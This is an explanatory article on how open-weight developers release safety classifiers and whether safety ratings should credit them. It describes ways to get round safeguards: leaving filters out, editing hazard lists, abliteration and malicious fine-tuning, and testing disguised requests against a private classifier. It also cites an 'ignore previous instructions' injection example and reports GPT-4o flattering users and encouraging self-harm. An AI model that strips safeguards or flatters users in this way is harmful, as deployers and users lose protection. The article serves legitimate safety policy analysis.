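# Whether safety ratings should credit classifiers and tools released with open-weight models

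## What developers release alongside open weights, and how it works

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training, usually billions of them. With the weights and some free software, a person can run the model on their own computer without the developer's involvement. Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI have all published models this way. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send their requests there.

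Anyone who runs an open-weight model is its deployer, whether a company with millions of customers or a student with a gaming computer.

Developers who publish weights often also publish a safety classifier, or guard model, which is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as allowed or not. A companion tool is any safety software, including a classifier, that a developer releases alongside open weights. The deployer chooses whether to run it, so organisations that rate AI developers on safety have to decide whether publishing one should raise a developer's score.

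### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

Built-in safeguards are part of the weights themselves. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026 for consumer hardware, has several. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card for a compressed version, the company trained the model on curated examples of safe behaviour, then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward and penalty, to penalise answers that broke its policies. Some developers also remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Everyone who downloads the weights gets these protections, whether they want them or not. A determined person can still weaken them by tampering, which means changing the weights or the model's internal workings, for example through further training.

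A system-level safeguard runs outside the model, usually as a filter on what users type or what the model returns. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company uses both kinds of safeguard in its own products, training its models to respond safely and also running classifiers over inputs and outputs. In some launches, the checks that use a reasoning model took up to 16 per cent of total computing power. ChatGPT users cannot switch off these checks because OpenAI runs them on its own machines. The deployer of an open-weight model runs the whole system and can therefore choose whether to use such checks.

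### One request through a guarded system

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's first safety classifier, gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to buy a tiger in America. A company could run that chatbot on an open-weight model and use Llama Guard as the filter.

The company's program first pastes the question into a template that contains a numbered list of hazard categories and an instruction to classify the user's message. It then sends the whole text to the guard, which returns "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", the guard adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories. Asking how to buy a tiger violates none of the categories, so the guard returns "safe" and the program forwards the question to the main model.

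In the example, the model answers that the user should go to the zoo and steal one. The program then fills in a second template with the question, the answer and an instruction to classify only the answer. This time the guard returns "unsafe" and the code for criminal planning, so the program withholds the answer and shows the user a refusal. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the same arrangement for Llama Guard 4, the 2025 version, in which the output check needs the user's question as context and the input check must not contain any answer.

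The guard returns a one-word verdict and perhaps a code, but the deployer's program has to do any blocking. The deployer could instead log the verdict, pass the case to a human reviewer or ignore it.

A deployer doesn't have to check both inputs and outputs. According to Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, hosted by NVIDIA, an input check catches a bad request before the model produces anything. An output check gives the model a chance to handle the request safely, so the user sees a block only when the answer is unsafe. In some internal tests, Meta found that input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more. Using both gives more protection but adds two runs of a 12-billion-parameter model to every exchange, which may be a burden for a small deployer.

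### What remains when a deployer loads only the weights

Meta's instructions for Muse Glimmer include a single command that downloads the model and runs it locally with a chat page in the browser, but doesn't load a classifier. The sample code in Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a launch article from the site where most developers publish their weights, doesn't load one either. It loads the model, passes it a message and prints the output.

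A system like this has no input check, no output check, and no program logic to act on them, so text passes directly between the user and the model. The only safeguard left is the training in the weights, which may still produce a refusal. The person who typed the command needed no attack or skill to avoid the filter, because it was never there. The developer will probably not find out that it is missing. Meta presents Muse Glimmer as a model that runs without any network access, which benefits privacy but also means the model can run without sending Meta any information about the software around it.

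In the same card, Meta reports that it evaluated Muse Glimmer in systems that included safeguards to filter prompts and responses, but it does not name the filters. Any results from those tests apply to a system with filters, which is different from the one someone gets by running the one-line command.

### Classifiers with a set list of hazards

Safety classifiers come in two broad designs, and they differ in who decides what counts as harmful.

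Llama Guard comes with the developer's own list of hazards, which originally had six: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses by hand. Inan and colleagues used three quarters of these to further train the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a general language model, and kept the rest for evaluation. By Llama Guard 4, the default list had grown to fourteen hazards, including defamation, privacy, election misinformation and "indiscriminate weapons", meaning chemical, biological, nuclear and similar arms. Thirteen follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Meta added the other, abuse of code interpreters.

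ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, is the same type of model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* groups it with Llama Guard as a "prebaked" safety model, one with built-in definitions of what is unsafe and a fixed set of categories. Deployers who use either model therefore start with Google's or Meta's definitions of harm.

Developers can edit Llama Guard's list of hazards, and Meta invites them to. The list is plain text in the template that the deployer's program fills in. Inan and colleagues designed the model for this. During training they sometimes deleted a violated category from the list and changed the correct label for that example to "safe", so that the model would learn to judge only by the listed categories. They also reported success with entirely new policies, either with the category descriptions alone or with two to four examples for each category. A deployer can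 therefore adapt Llama Guard without retraining it. A deployer can also remove "indiscriminate weapons" from the list, and the guard should then, by design, pass a question about nerve gas that violates no other category.

### Classifiers that take a written policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard checks text against a policy that the deployer writes in ordinary language, rather than a built-in list of hazards. The deployer sends the policy to the classifier along with the text to check. OpenAI gives the example of a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating, which no general list of hazards would include. The classifier writes out its reasoning, which the deployer can inspect, and then gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies.

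OpenAI made the tool by further training its open-weight gpt-oss models, in two sizes of about 20 and 120 billion parameters. It used an approach developed for an internal system, Safety Reasoner, that rewards a model during training for matching human experts' judgements on whether content breaks a given policy. In the user guide, OpenAI advises writing the policy in four parts (instructions, definitions, criteria and examples) and keeping it to roughly 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words). Policies of up to about 10,000 tokens work, but short ones did better in early tests. The tool is somewhat less accurate when given several policies at once.

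OpenAI acknowledges that the tool's reasoning takes a lot of time and computing power, and that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better than the tool. In its own products, the company first runs small, fast classifiers to select content for closer review.

Shieldstral, which Mistral AI released in August 2026, gets a similar flexibility from a much smaller model of 3 billion parameters. The deployer phrases the policy as a yes/no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and submits it with the text or image in question. As the technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), sets out, the classifier writes no explanation. It computes one number for the word "yes" and another for the word "no", here *z*<sub>yes</sub> and *z*<sub>no</sub>, and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

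*s* = exp(*z*<sub>yes</sub>) / (exp(*z*<sub>yes</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>no</sub>))

If *z*<sub>yes</sub> is 2 and *z*<sub>no</sub> is 0, the score is about 0.88. The default cut-off is 0.5, so the classifier's answer is yes. A deployer who moves the cut-off to 0.9 lets the same item through. Lowering the cut-off tends to raise both recall, which is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that it flags. The meaning of a "yes" also depends on the question. It is a warning if the question is about promoting violence, but it may be a good result if the question is "Did the assistant refuse the request?"

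Mistral AI trained a small model to follow unfamiliar policies using about 54 million samples. For many of these, a language model rewrote a harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a closely related one, for instance by describing an assault but no kidnapping. The training data then paired the text with a question about each rule, one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". The aim was to teach the model the difference between similar policies, since a model that relied on a general sense of what looks unsafe would get one of the two questions wrong.

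Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* says that most guard models build their categories into the weights and need retraining for a new setting. Mistral AI was introducing a competing product, and its description does not quite fit Llama Guard, whose template deployers can edit. A better-supported difference is that Llama Guard 4 checks for fourteen hazards as soon as it is downloaded, while gpt-oss-safeguard has nothing to enforce until somebody supplies a policy.

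*SingGuard* (2026), a paper on another guard model of this kind, defines the classifier as a function *f*(*x*, *P*) → (*y*, *z*, *c*), where *x* is the content and *P* is the set of rules that the deployer has switched on. It returns a verdict *y* of safe or unsafe, an optional explanation *z*, and the rule *c* that the content triggered. Because the verdict also depends on *P*, the guard may label a risk "safe" simply because no active rule covers it.

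### Other tools

Policy templates fill part of that gap. In March 2026, OpenAI published prewritten policies on six areas of risk to teenagers, including graphic violence and dangerous online challenges. OpenAI describes them in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) as a starting point that developers should adapt, and notes that they do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies. A template is only text, so it has no effect until a deployer pairs it with a classifier.

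Prompt-injection detectors look for text, often hidden in a web page or document, that tries to make a model drop its instructions and follow an attacker's. A jailbreak is a similar attempt by the user. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* scores text for such attempts. In Meta's demonstration, a message that begins by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000, and a benign one scores 0.001. The detector takes in only 512 tokens at a time, so the deployer has to split longer texts and scan each piece. Meta also publishes Code Shield, which screens the code that a model writes.

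On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a classifier that scores images, including AI-generated ones, for signs of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI distributes it on different terms from gpt-oss-safeguard. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, vetted organisations can use it free of charge through OpenAI's API, a connection over which their software sends requests to OpenAI's servers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) lists the Tech Coalition and ROOST, a group that builds open safety tools, among the first with access. A hobbyist who runs an open-weight image model at home has no obvious way to get it. Among older tools, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to hash matching, which compares an image's digital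 fingerprint with a list of known abuse images, and to classifiers from Google and the organisation Thorn for images that aren't yet on any list.

### From Llama Guard to late 2026

Meta published Llama Guard in December 2023, largely on the argument that existing moderation tools did not suit chatbots. According to Inan and colleagues, those tools did not distinguish the user's words from the model's, enforced one policy, and ran only on their owners' servers, so others could not adapt them. Google's ShieldGemma followed in 2024. Meta released Llama Guard 3 in several sizes, one small enough for phones and similar devices, and then Llama Guard 4, which reached Hugging Face on 29 April 2025 according to NVIDIA (2025). OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025 and the teen policies on 24 March 2026. Shieldstral was released on 4 August 2026.

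Over these three years the tools became less tied to particular models. Meta designed Llama Guard 4 to work with the Llama 4 line, and the two share some components. Mistral AI released Shieldstral as a standalone product for use with any model. Six days later, Meta, which had started the practice of releasing classifiers with open weights, released Muse Glimmer without one.

| Open-weight release | Safety classifier from the same developer | What the developer tells deployers |
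|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta, 2025) | Llama Guard 4, built for this line of models | They should deploy it, together with Prompt Guard and Code Shield |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | gpt-oss-safeguard, a further-trained version of the same models | They decide how to use its verdicts, if at all |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta, August 2026) | None among the released files | They should add guardrails suited to their use |

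The extra files released with Muse Glimmer are an encoder that lets the model process images and a small helper model that speeds it up. Deployers can add Llama Guard 4, which Meta still offers for download. But Meta does not include it in the list of released files or name a specific tool in the model card's advice on guardrails.

Three releases by two American companies are weak evidence for any claim about open-weight developers in general, including Chinese ones. They do show that a developer may depart from its earlier practice, so a rater has to look at each release.

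### Five degrees of attachment

"Released with a safety classifier" can mean anything from a link on another page to a filter the user cannot avoid. This section distinguishes five degrees of integration.

The loosest arrangement is a tool that is only available separately, such as Shieldstral, ShieldGemma or gpt-oss-safeguard. Although gpt-oss-safeguard is related to gpt-oss, OpenAI leaves it to developers to decide "how, if at all," to use its conclusions. For those who have chosen to run it, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) recommends using it to classify content and not to chat with the public.

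At the next level up, the developer recommends the tool in the main model's documentation. Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield reach at least this level. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces Meta's model card, which states that developers "should deploy" all three with Llama models or other language models. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, interprets the Llama 4 card as going further and stating that Meta did not design the model to run on its own. The recommendation for Muse Glimmer is weaker because it asks for guardrails "as required or appropriate" and leaves the deployer to find them.

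Meta's three tools also reach the next degree, which is being on by default in the supplied code. Meta states in the same card that all of its reference demos include them, so a developer who builds on a demo has the filters running from the start unless they remove them. Such defaults can matter a good deal for people in a hurry, but they apply only to those who start from Meta's demos, not to someone who loads Llama 4 through other software.

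A developer could go further and require the tool in the model's licence. A company that ran the model without a filter would then be in breach, and the developer would have grounds to act against it. OpenAI, Mistral AI and Meta released gpt-oss, Shieldstral and Muse Glimmer, respectively, under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the files and has no clause on safety filters. Llama 4 has Meta's own licence, and the "should" in its model card reads as advice.

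The tightest degree is technical enforcement, where the model cannot run unless the filter runs too. No tool described here achieves this for downloaded weights, and it is hard to see how one could, because the deployer controls the computer and can delete the few lines of code that call the filter. A company can easily enforce a filter if it keeps the weights to itself, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI also controls who may use the CSAM classifier, but this is not technical enforcement, because an outside organisation's image model will run without the classifier.

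### What it means to credit a practice

A rubric is the set of written criteria and weights that a rater uses to score developers, and crediting a practice means giving a developer points for it. The points depend on how the rater words the criterion. Meta met the criterion "The developer publishes safety tools for deployers" by uploading Llama Guard 4, because that criterion is about the developer's conduct. The upload alone does not help meet a criterion such as "The model resists misuse by people who download it", which is about how the model holds up in other people's hands.

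In a hypothetical rubric, protection against misuse is worth ten points. Two developers publish equally capable models with the same refusal training, which earns each of them five points. One also publishes a classifier and recommends it in the documentation. A rater who credits the classifier might give that developer seven points. A rater who counts only what is present in every downloaded copy of the model would give both developers five.

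## The case against crediting a safeguard that deployers can leave out

The rater who gives both developers five points can defend the score by pointing out that whoever runs the model also decides whether to run the classifier. Someone who has the weights on their own computer and wants the model's help with a crime has no reason to install a filter that would block their requests, so publishing the classifier does nothing to slow them down.

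### The worst case

A worst-case assessment asks how much harm a person could do if they set the model up in whatever way suited them best. Let *C* be the set of all the setups open to a deployer, including versions they could make by tampering, and let *h*(*c*) be the harm that a malicious deployer could do with setup *c*. The worst-case risk of the release is then

*R* = max *h*(*c*), over every *c* in *C*

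Suppose the bare model scores 8 on some scale of harm, and the model with a classifier scores 3. Publishing the classifier adds the filtered setup to *C* but does not remove the bare model, so *R*, the larger of the two scores, is still 8. If the developer had instead removed hazardous material from the training data and brought the bare model's score down to 5, *R* would fall to 5, provided that nobody could cheaply train the missing knowledge back in. With a closed model, the company can choose to offer only the filtered setup, so the same classifier brings *R* down to 3.

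In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept most of this reasoning, although some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. They write that after release "safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply". They therefore advise developers to assess what a well-resourced person could make the model do by training it further, and to set a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones.

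Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip out a model's safeguards and upload the result for everybody else, so a developer can't rely on most people lacking the skill to attack a model. Removing a separate classifier doesn't require a skilled team, because deployers can just leave it out.

Developers rarely test open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning (further training meant to make a model harmful), although assessing the worst case requires it, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda. A rater who takes the worst-case view will often have to estimate *R* without such tests.

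### Stable Diffusion's removable filter

An early real-world case is Stable Diffusion 1.0, an image generator whose weights Stability AI released in August 2022 with a classifier to block sexual images. The classifier was on by default, but users could trivially disable it. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, conclude that the classifier, the licence terms and the company's other measures were "no substantial barrier to misuse". Modified versions of the model became common tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent.

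In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, after filtering adult content out of the training data. On Civitai, a site where people share image models and their output, Kamachee and colleagues found more than 179,000 search results for sexual content made with the first generation of models and 128 for the second. Those totals probably overstate the effect of filtering, because people made far less content of any kind with the second generation. The ratio of sexual to ordinary variants of the model fell less steeply, from 0.49 to 0.20. Kamachee and colleagues describe the link between filtering and the decline as an association, and note that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may have contributed.

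The Stability AI case is good evidence that a filter users can switch off will not prevent large-scale deliberate misuse. Nobody knows how much misuse there would have been if the company had released no filter, so the case cannot show whether the filter had some smaller effect.

### The criterion of Casper and colleagues

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make the same concern a formal criterion for choosing the sixteen unsolved research problems in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They consider only technical safeguards with "distinct implications" for open-weight models, meaning safeguards that developers can apply to an open-weight release and that users cannot trivially disable. Filters for harmful outputs are their example of a safeguard that does not qualify, because users can trivially disable them and developers of closed models use them too.

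Five groups of methods do qualify: curating training data, training a model to resist tampering, testing it under tampering, releasing it in stages, and tracing copies and modified versions after release.

Casper and colleagues see value in the filters they exclude, though a rater could easily read the exclusion as a verdict that filters are worthless. They write that such tools "can be very valuable to release alongside open-weight models", in the same sentence in which they call them trivial to disable. They also describe guard models from Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA as "meaningful contributions" to open-weight safety. Their criterion defines the scope of a research paper, and they caution that this focus does not mean the included methods are the most useful or important.

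Using the criterion as a scoring rule would also produce results that few raters would want. Casper and colleagues exclude ordinary safety training that does not resist tampering, along with usage policies, incident reporting and standard tests of a model's answers. To be consistent, a rater who denied classifiers credit because the paper excludes them would have to take away the five points that both hypothetical developers earned for refusal training. The same rater would give points for tracing methods, which mostly help people study misuse after it happens. Raters can still use the observation behind the exclusion, that a user can remove the filter with almost no effort, but they need their own argument for how many points a developer should lose because of it.

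Kamachee and colleagues apply the same criterion to image and video generators. Casper is a lead author of both papers, so this is not an independent opinion.

### No way to switch the tool on later

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model it offered in ChatGPT. People outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face. OpenAI could have deleted its own upload, but not the copies on other people's machines.

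*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models have "no undo button". Companies with opposite commercial interests agree on this point. Thinking Machines, which favours open release, acknowledges in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it is irreversible. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a closed-model developer that competes with free models, wrote in July 2026 that nobody can withdraw weights after release and that guardrails are very difficult to apply to them.

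Suppose a developer learns, a month after release, that its model gives good instructions for making a poison nobody had tested for. If the company hosted the model itself, it could add a rule to its filter that afternoon and cover every user. If it had released the weights, it could publish an improved classifier just as quickly but could not install it on other people's computers. Tse and colleagues note that updates to open-weight models work only if the people running them choose to adopt them. Someone who wants to make the poison won't adopt the new classifier. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that Z.AI can guard the version of its model that it hosts, but those protections disappear when someone runs the weights on their own hardware.

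*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that because release is irreversible, everything a developer does beforehand matters more. This gives raters a reason to reward protections that are already in the weights at release.

Irreversibility, however, also affects built-in safeguards, because the developer cannot repair faulty refusal training in downloaded copies. If the deployer cooperates, a separate classifier is easier to fix, since the deployer can replace it without changing the main model. Irreversibility therefore counts against the classifier only when the deployer does not cooperate, and under the worst-case argument the classifier already gets no credit in that case.

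### Whether the credit is too cheap

A rater also has to consider how developers will respond to the score. If a rubric gives two points for publishing a classifier and two for removing hazardous material from the training data, developers may choose whichever is easier. The first Llama Guard needed only about 10,000 labelled examples, and publishing it did not make Meta's main models less capable or delay their release. A company that already has a classifier can recommend it with every new model at almost no expense.

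Work on the weights is riskier for the developer than building a separate safeguard. According to Casper and colleagues, a company may learn only after a long training run that its data filtering was ineffective, and may then have to train the model again from scratch. Training methods that do make a model withstand repeated rounds of tampering tend to damage its general knowledge and fluency. A developer who wanted four points would have to do both jobs, but one who would settle for two could release the separate safeguard alone and avoid these risks.

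The difference in cost is not always so large. Casper and colleagues cite a data-filtering method that used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. And not every classifier is cheap to make; Shieldstral was trained on 54 million samples. The objection is strongest against a developer who makes a small classifier once and is repeatedly credited for it.

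There does not seem to be any documented case of a developer doing less safety work on its weights because it could get credit for a classifier. Casper and colleagues come closest, warning that a lack of common tampering tests may encourage developers "to game evaluations with superficial safeguards", but they do not name classifiers as such a safeguard. They also caution researchers about "safety washing", or passing off other work as progress on safety, again without mentioning companion tools.

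Their survey of documentation for a popular 2025 model family from each of ten organisations gives a little indirect evidence. None of the ten reported training to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported tests under tampering. Developers may have neglected this work because easier credit was available, but they may also have lacked an effective method or done the work without reporting it.

Comparing the survey with the list of companies that publish guard models slightly favours the developers. Alibaba, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and OpenAI have all published guard models, and all five reported at least some safety-related curation of training data, although Alibaba and Google gave it no more than three sentences. Of the other five organisations, only Microsoft reported any. If classifiers were displacing work on the weights, the opposite pattern would be more likely. But ten organisations are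 a very small sample, and large companies may do more of everything, so nobody has properly tested the displacement argument. A better test would compare what developers do before and after a prominent rating starts to reward classifiers.

### How far the argument reaches

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because people can bypass them. He did not distinguish between filters and refusal training. The article also describes abliteration, a form of tampering that stops a model from refusing requests, and reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated".

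If Cappos is right about every safeguard, a rater has no reason to prefer built-in ones. The set *C* includes tampered models, so a protection that anyone can strip out leaves *R* at 8, just as a missing filter does, and both hypothetical developers should score zero. To justify giving them five points each, the rater has to show that removing the refusal training takes real effort. Some built-in safeguards are harder to remove than others, and Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data among the most durable. Under a worst-case standard, credit for a built-in safeguard therefore depends on how much work an attacker must do to remove it.

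The argument also assumes that the attacker is the deployer. Tse and colleagues note that running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. People who lack these have to use a service that somebody else operates, and if that service runs a classifier, it hinders them, at least until they find a service without one. The claim that attackers choose their own setup is strongest for small models that run on a home computer and for attackers with money, and weaker for a lone amateur who wants to use a very large model, which may also be more dangerous.

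Even where the attacker chooses the setup, a rater has to decide whether the score should measure deliberate misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users of open-weight models lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. Tse and colleagues say that developers cannot rely on system-level safeguards, but they still credit guard models with helping to prevent accidental misuse. Both can be true because *R* is a maximum and depends only on the most dangerous setup. An average over all deployers would fall if some of them ran the classifier and it stopped some harm.

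Raters therefore have good grounds to give a skippable classifier no credit under a criterion about determined attackers. The same reasoning does not justify a zero under a criterion about accidents, or about how a company's chatbot treats its customers. It also matters less for weaker models. Tse and colleagues would allow full open release of a model if the risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone has maliciously modified it. For such a model, the worst case gives a rater little reason to score one safeguard above another.

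## The case for counting the tools as risk mitigation

People who want raters to credit companion tools usually have a well-meaning deployer in mind. A small company might build a homework helper on an open-weight model and worry that it will describe dangerous online challenges to a twelve-year-old. The company would run a filter but lacks the staff or data to build one, and a free classifier from a large developer removes that obstacle.

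### What a free classifier saves a deployer

OpenAI says that to build a traditional classifier, staff collect and label thousands of safe and unsafe examples by hand. If they later change the rules, they have to retrain the classifier. OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard works especially well when examples are scarce, because the deployer only has to write a policy.

Writing a policy is hard too. When OpenAI released its policies on risks to teenagers, it said that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, and that the resulting rules can leave gaps or block too much. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an organisation that advises families on media and technology, said many developers are "starting from scratch" and that the policies help set a "safety floor". His organisation had advised OpenAI on the policies, so he is not neutral. "Floor" also overstates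 their effect, since deployers can ignore them.

François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, add that open safety tools often duplicate one another or don't work together, so deployers spend time and money integrating them. This affects people who build on open models most, because most closed models offered through an API already come with some protection, such as input and output filters. François and colleagues expect regulation and concern about reputation to push companies towards safety, but they call lower barriers "another powerful lever".

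How much harm a free classifier prevents depends on how many people use it who would otherwise have had no filter. Let *p* be the share of deployers who would run a filter anyway, and *q* the share who run one once the free classifier exists. Let *e* be the share of harm that a filter stops, and *H* the harm that all the deployers' systems would cause with no filters at all. If harm is spread evenly and all filters work equally well, publishing the classifier prevents

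(*q* − *p*) × *e* × *H*

Suppose 1,000 deployers run systems that would each give ten harmful answers a year without a filter, so *H* is 10,000. A filter stops 70 per cent of harmful answers. If 200 deployers would have run one anyway, and 500 in total do after the release, the release prevents 0.3 × 0.7 × 10,000 = 2,100 harmful answers. A rater who counted all 500 users would get 3,500, crediting the developer with 1,400 that filters would have stopped without the release.

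These figures are invented, and the assumption that harm is spread evenly favors the tools. If ten malicious deployers who never install filters caused half of the harm, the same 300 extra users would prevent only about 1,060 harmful answers. The total would fall further if some deployers replaced better filters of their own with the free one. It would still be well above zero, and the worst-case measure *R* would count none of this reduction in harm.

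### Defence in depth

OpenAI's main argument is based on "defense in depth", the practice of using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. It describes classifiers as a primary layer of defense for its own and other companies' language models.

Suppose refusal training stops 90 of every 100 harmful requests, and a classifier catches 70 per cent of the harmful requests it sees. If the classifier does equally well on the ten that refusal training misses, three get through, compared with ten if the deployer leaves the classifier out. In practice, a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the classifier, so more than three may get through.

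A separate layer is also quicker to adjust. OpenAI often launches a new model with strict policies in Safety Reasoner, its internal classifier, and changes them as it learns how people use the model. Deployers can do the same with gpt-oss-safeguard.

OpenAI says it releases open-weight models to broaden access to AI, and that developers should have capable models "as well as the tools and policies to deploy them safely and responsibly". On this view, the classifier is part of a responsible release.

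OpenAI had already warned deployers in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that "in some contexts" they "will need to implement extra safeguards" to reproduce the system-level protections in its own products. It called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems and make their own decisions about safety.

A supporter can argue that a developer who points out this gap and then supplies a tool to fill it has done more than one who only points it out. That seems right, but the credit should depend on when the tool arrives. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October. For twelve weeks, deployers had OpenAI's warning but not its classifier, although they could have used another company's. A rater who scored the release at launch could not have credited gpt-oss-safeguard.

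OpenAI and Thinking Machines both support open release, but they assessed catastrophic misuse by looking at what someone could do with a modified model. OpenAI did not rely on deployers adding filters when it judged this risk. It fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and its safety advisers concluded that even this version stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold. Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst its Inkling models could do, along with internal tests and tests by four outside organisations. It concluded that releasing the models was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Defence in depth is therefore a better argument for crediting the tools against everyday harms than against a determined attacker.

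### Meta's case for judging the whole system

Meta has long treated Llama models as parts of larger systems. Its researchers found that Llama 3 complied with clearly malicious prompts up to 26 per cent of the time, but wrote that they expected guardrails "as a best practice in all deployments". If all deployments had used guardrails, that rate would have been a poor guide to what users would encounter. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* calls the expectation wishful thinking, because Meta's "safety layer" was an optional download.

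The argument for looking at the system does not depend on Meta's optimism. François and colleagues write that safety is at least as much a property of the system as of the model. People will accept different levels of harm in a school than in a hospital, and a developer who publishes weights does not know where they will be used. Someone who knows the setting has to choose the safeguards, and a classifier with an editable policy lets them do so. A rater who tests only the bare model will miss this part of safety.

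In a report on its members' methods, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that some of those methods, including classifiers and user monitoring, "may also be relevant" to downstream developers who set up their own systems. That supports using the tools, but leaves open how much credit the original model's developer should get for publishing them.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026) sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta rates a model's risk without safeguards, then decides whether the safeguards in the planned deployment reduce that risk to "moderate or lower". If a model had dangerous cyber skills, Meta would test it again with the system-level protections "available for the given deployment scenario", such as classifiers, rate limits and abuse monitoring.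 Meta also names LlamaFirewall, an open-source tool that looks for prompt injection, as a protection it deploys itself.

Meta's framework counts classifiers as mitigation when they are part of the deployment under assessment. It does not say whether a classifier counts if Meta publishes it alongside an open-weight model and leaves others to install it. Meta mentions its open safety tools and its guidance for deployers, but does not say that either lowers an open-weight model's risk rating.

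Meta's testing rules suggest that such a classifier should get little credit for reducing the risk of catastrophic misuse. For open-weight releases, Meta assumes adversaries who can change a model's behaviour through further training, and anyone able to do that can also leave out a filter. Meta also takes into account tools already in circulation that could make the model more capable. Counting these doesn't require crediting safety tools that are just as easy to download, because an attacker has good reason to use tools that add capability but no reason to use ones that restrict misuse.

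Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from the same month, shows how much safeguards can lower a hosted system's risk rating. Meta rated Muse Spark, the model behind its assistant Meta AI, "high risk" for chemical and biological misuse when tested without safeguards. Refusal mechanisms, detection of persistent malicious users and long-term monitoring brought the rating down to "moderate or lower". The last two depend on Meta seeing the traffic, which it cannot do when someone runs weights privately. The surrounding system also does not always add much protection. In tests of cyber misuse, attacks succeeded 9.0 per cent of the time against the model and 8.2 per cent against Meta AI.

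Meta says that its framework's standards apply to open, API and closed releases alike, but the safeguards can still differ. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that when Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters, on 15 October 2026, it gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights. This training is a built-in safeguard. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. If Meta believed that published filters worked as well as hosted ones, security would be a weaker reason to hold back its best models.

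### The Columbia Convening

The proceedings by François and colleagues come from the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Columbia University funded and hosted it. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists took part, after a smaller group had spent six weeks preparing a background paper.

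The participants concluded that openness can improve safety because outsiders can inspect models and tools, people can fix problems without waiting for the original developer, and communities can apply standards that suit their own culture and language. Deployers who control their own safety tools are also less exposed to a supplier's unexpected update. The participants called for more open tools that work together, and they made better content filters and shared safety infrastructure two of their five research priorities.

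François and colleagues compare releasing safety tools to publishing cybersecurity tools, citing the US cybersecurity agency's view that publication helps defenders more than it helps attackers, who often get hold of the tools anyway. The comparison only partly fits safety classifiers, because an attacker with a private copy of a classifier can try disguised requests on it until one passes, then use that request against a company that runs the same classifier. A deployer who had no filter before still gains, but the protection may be weaker than if the classifier were secret.

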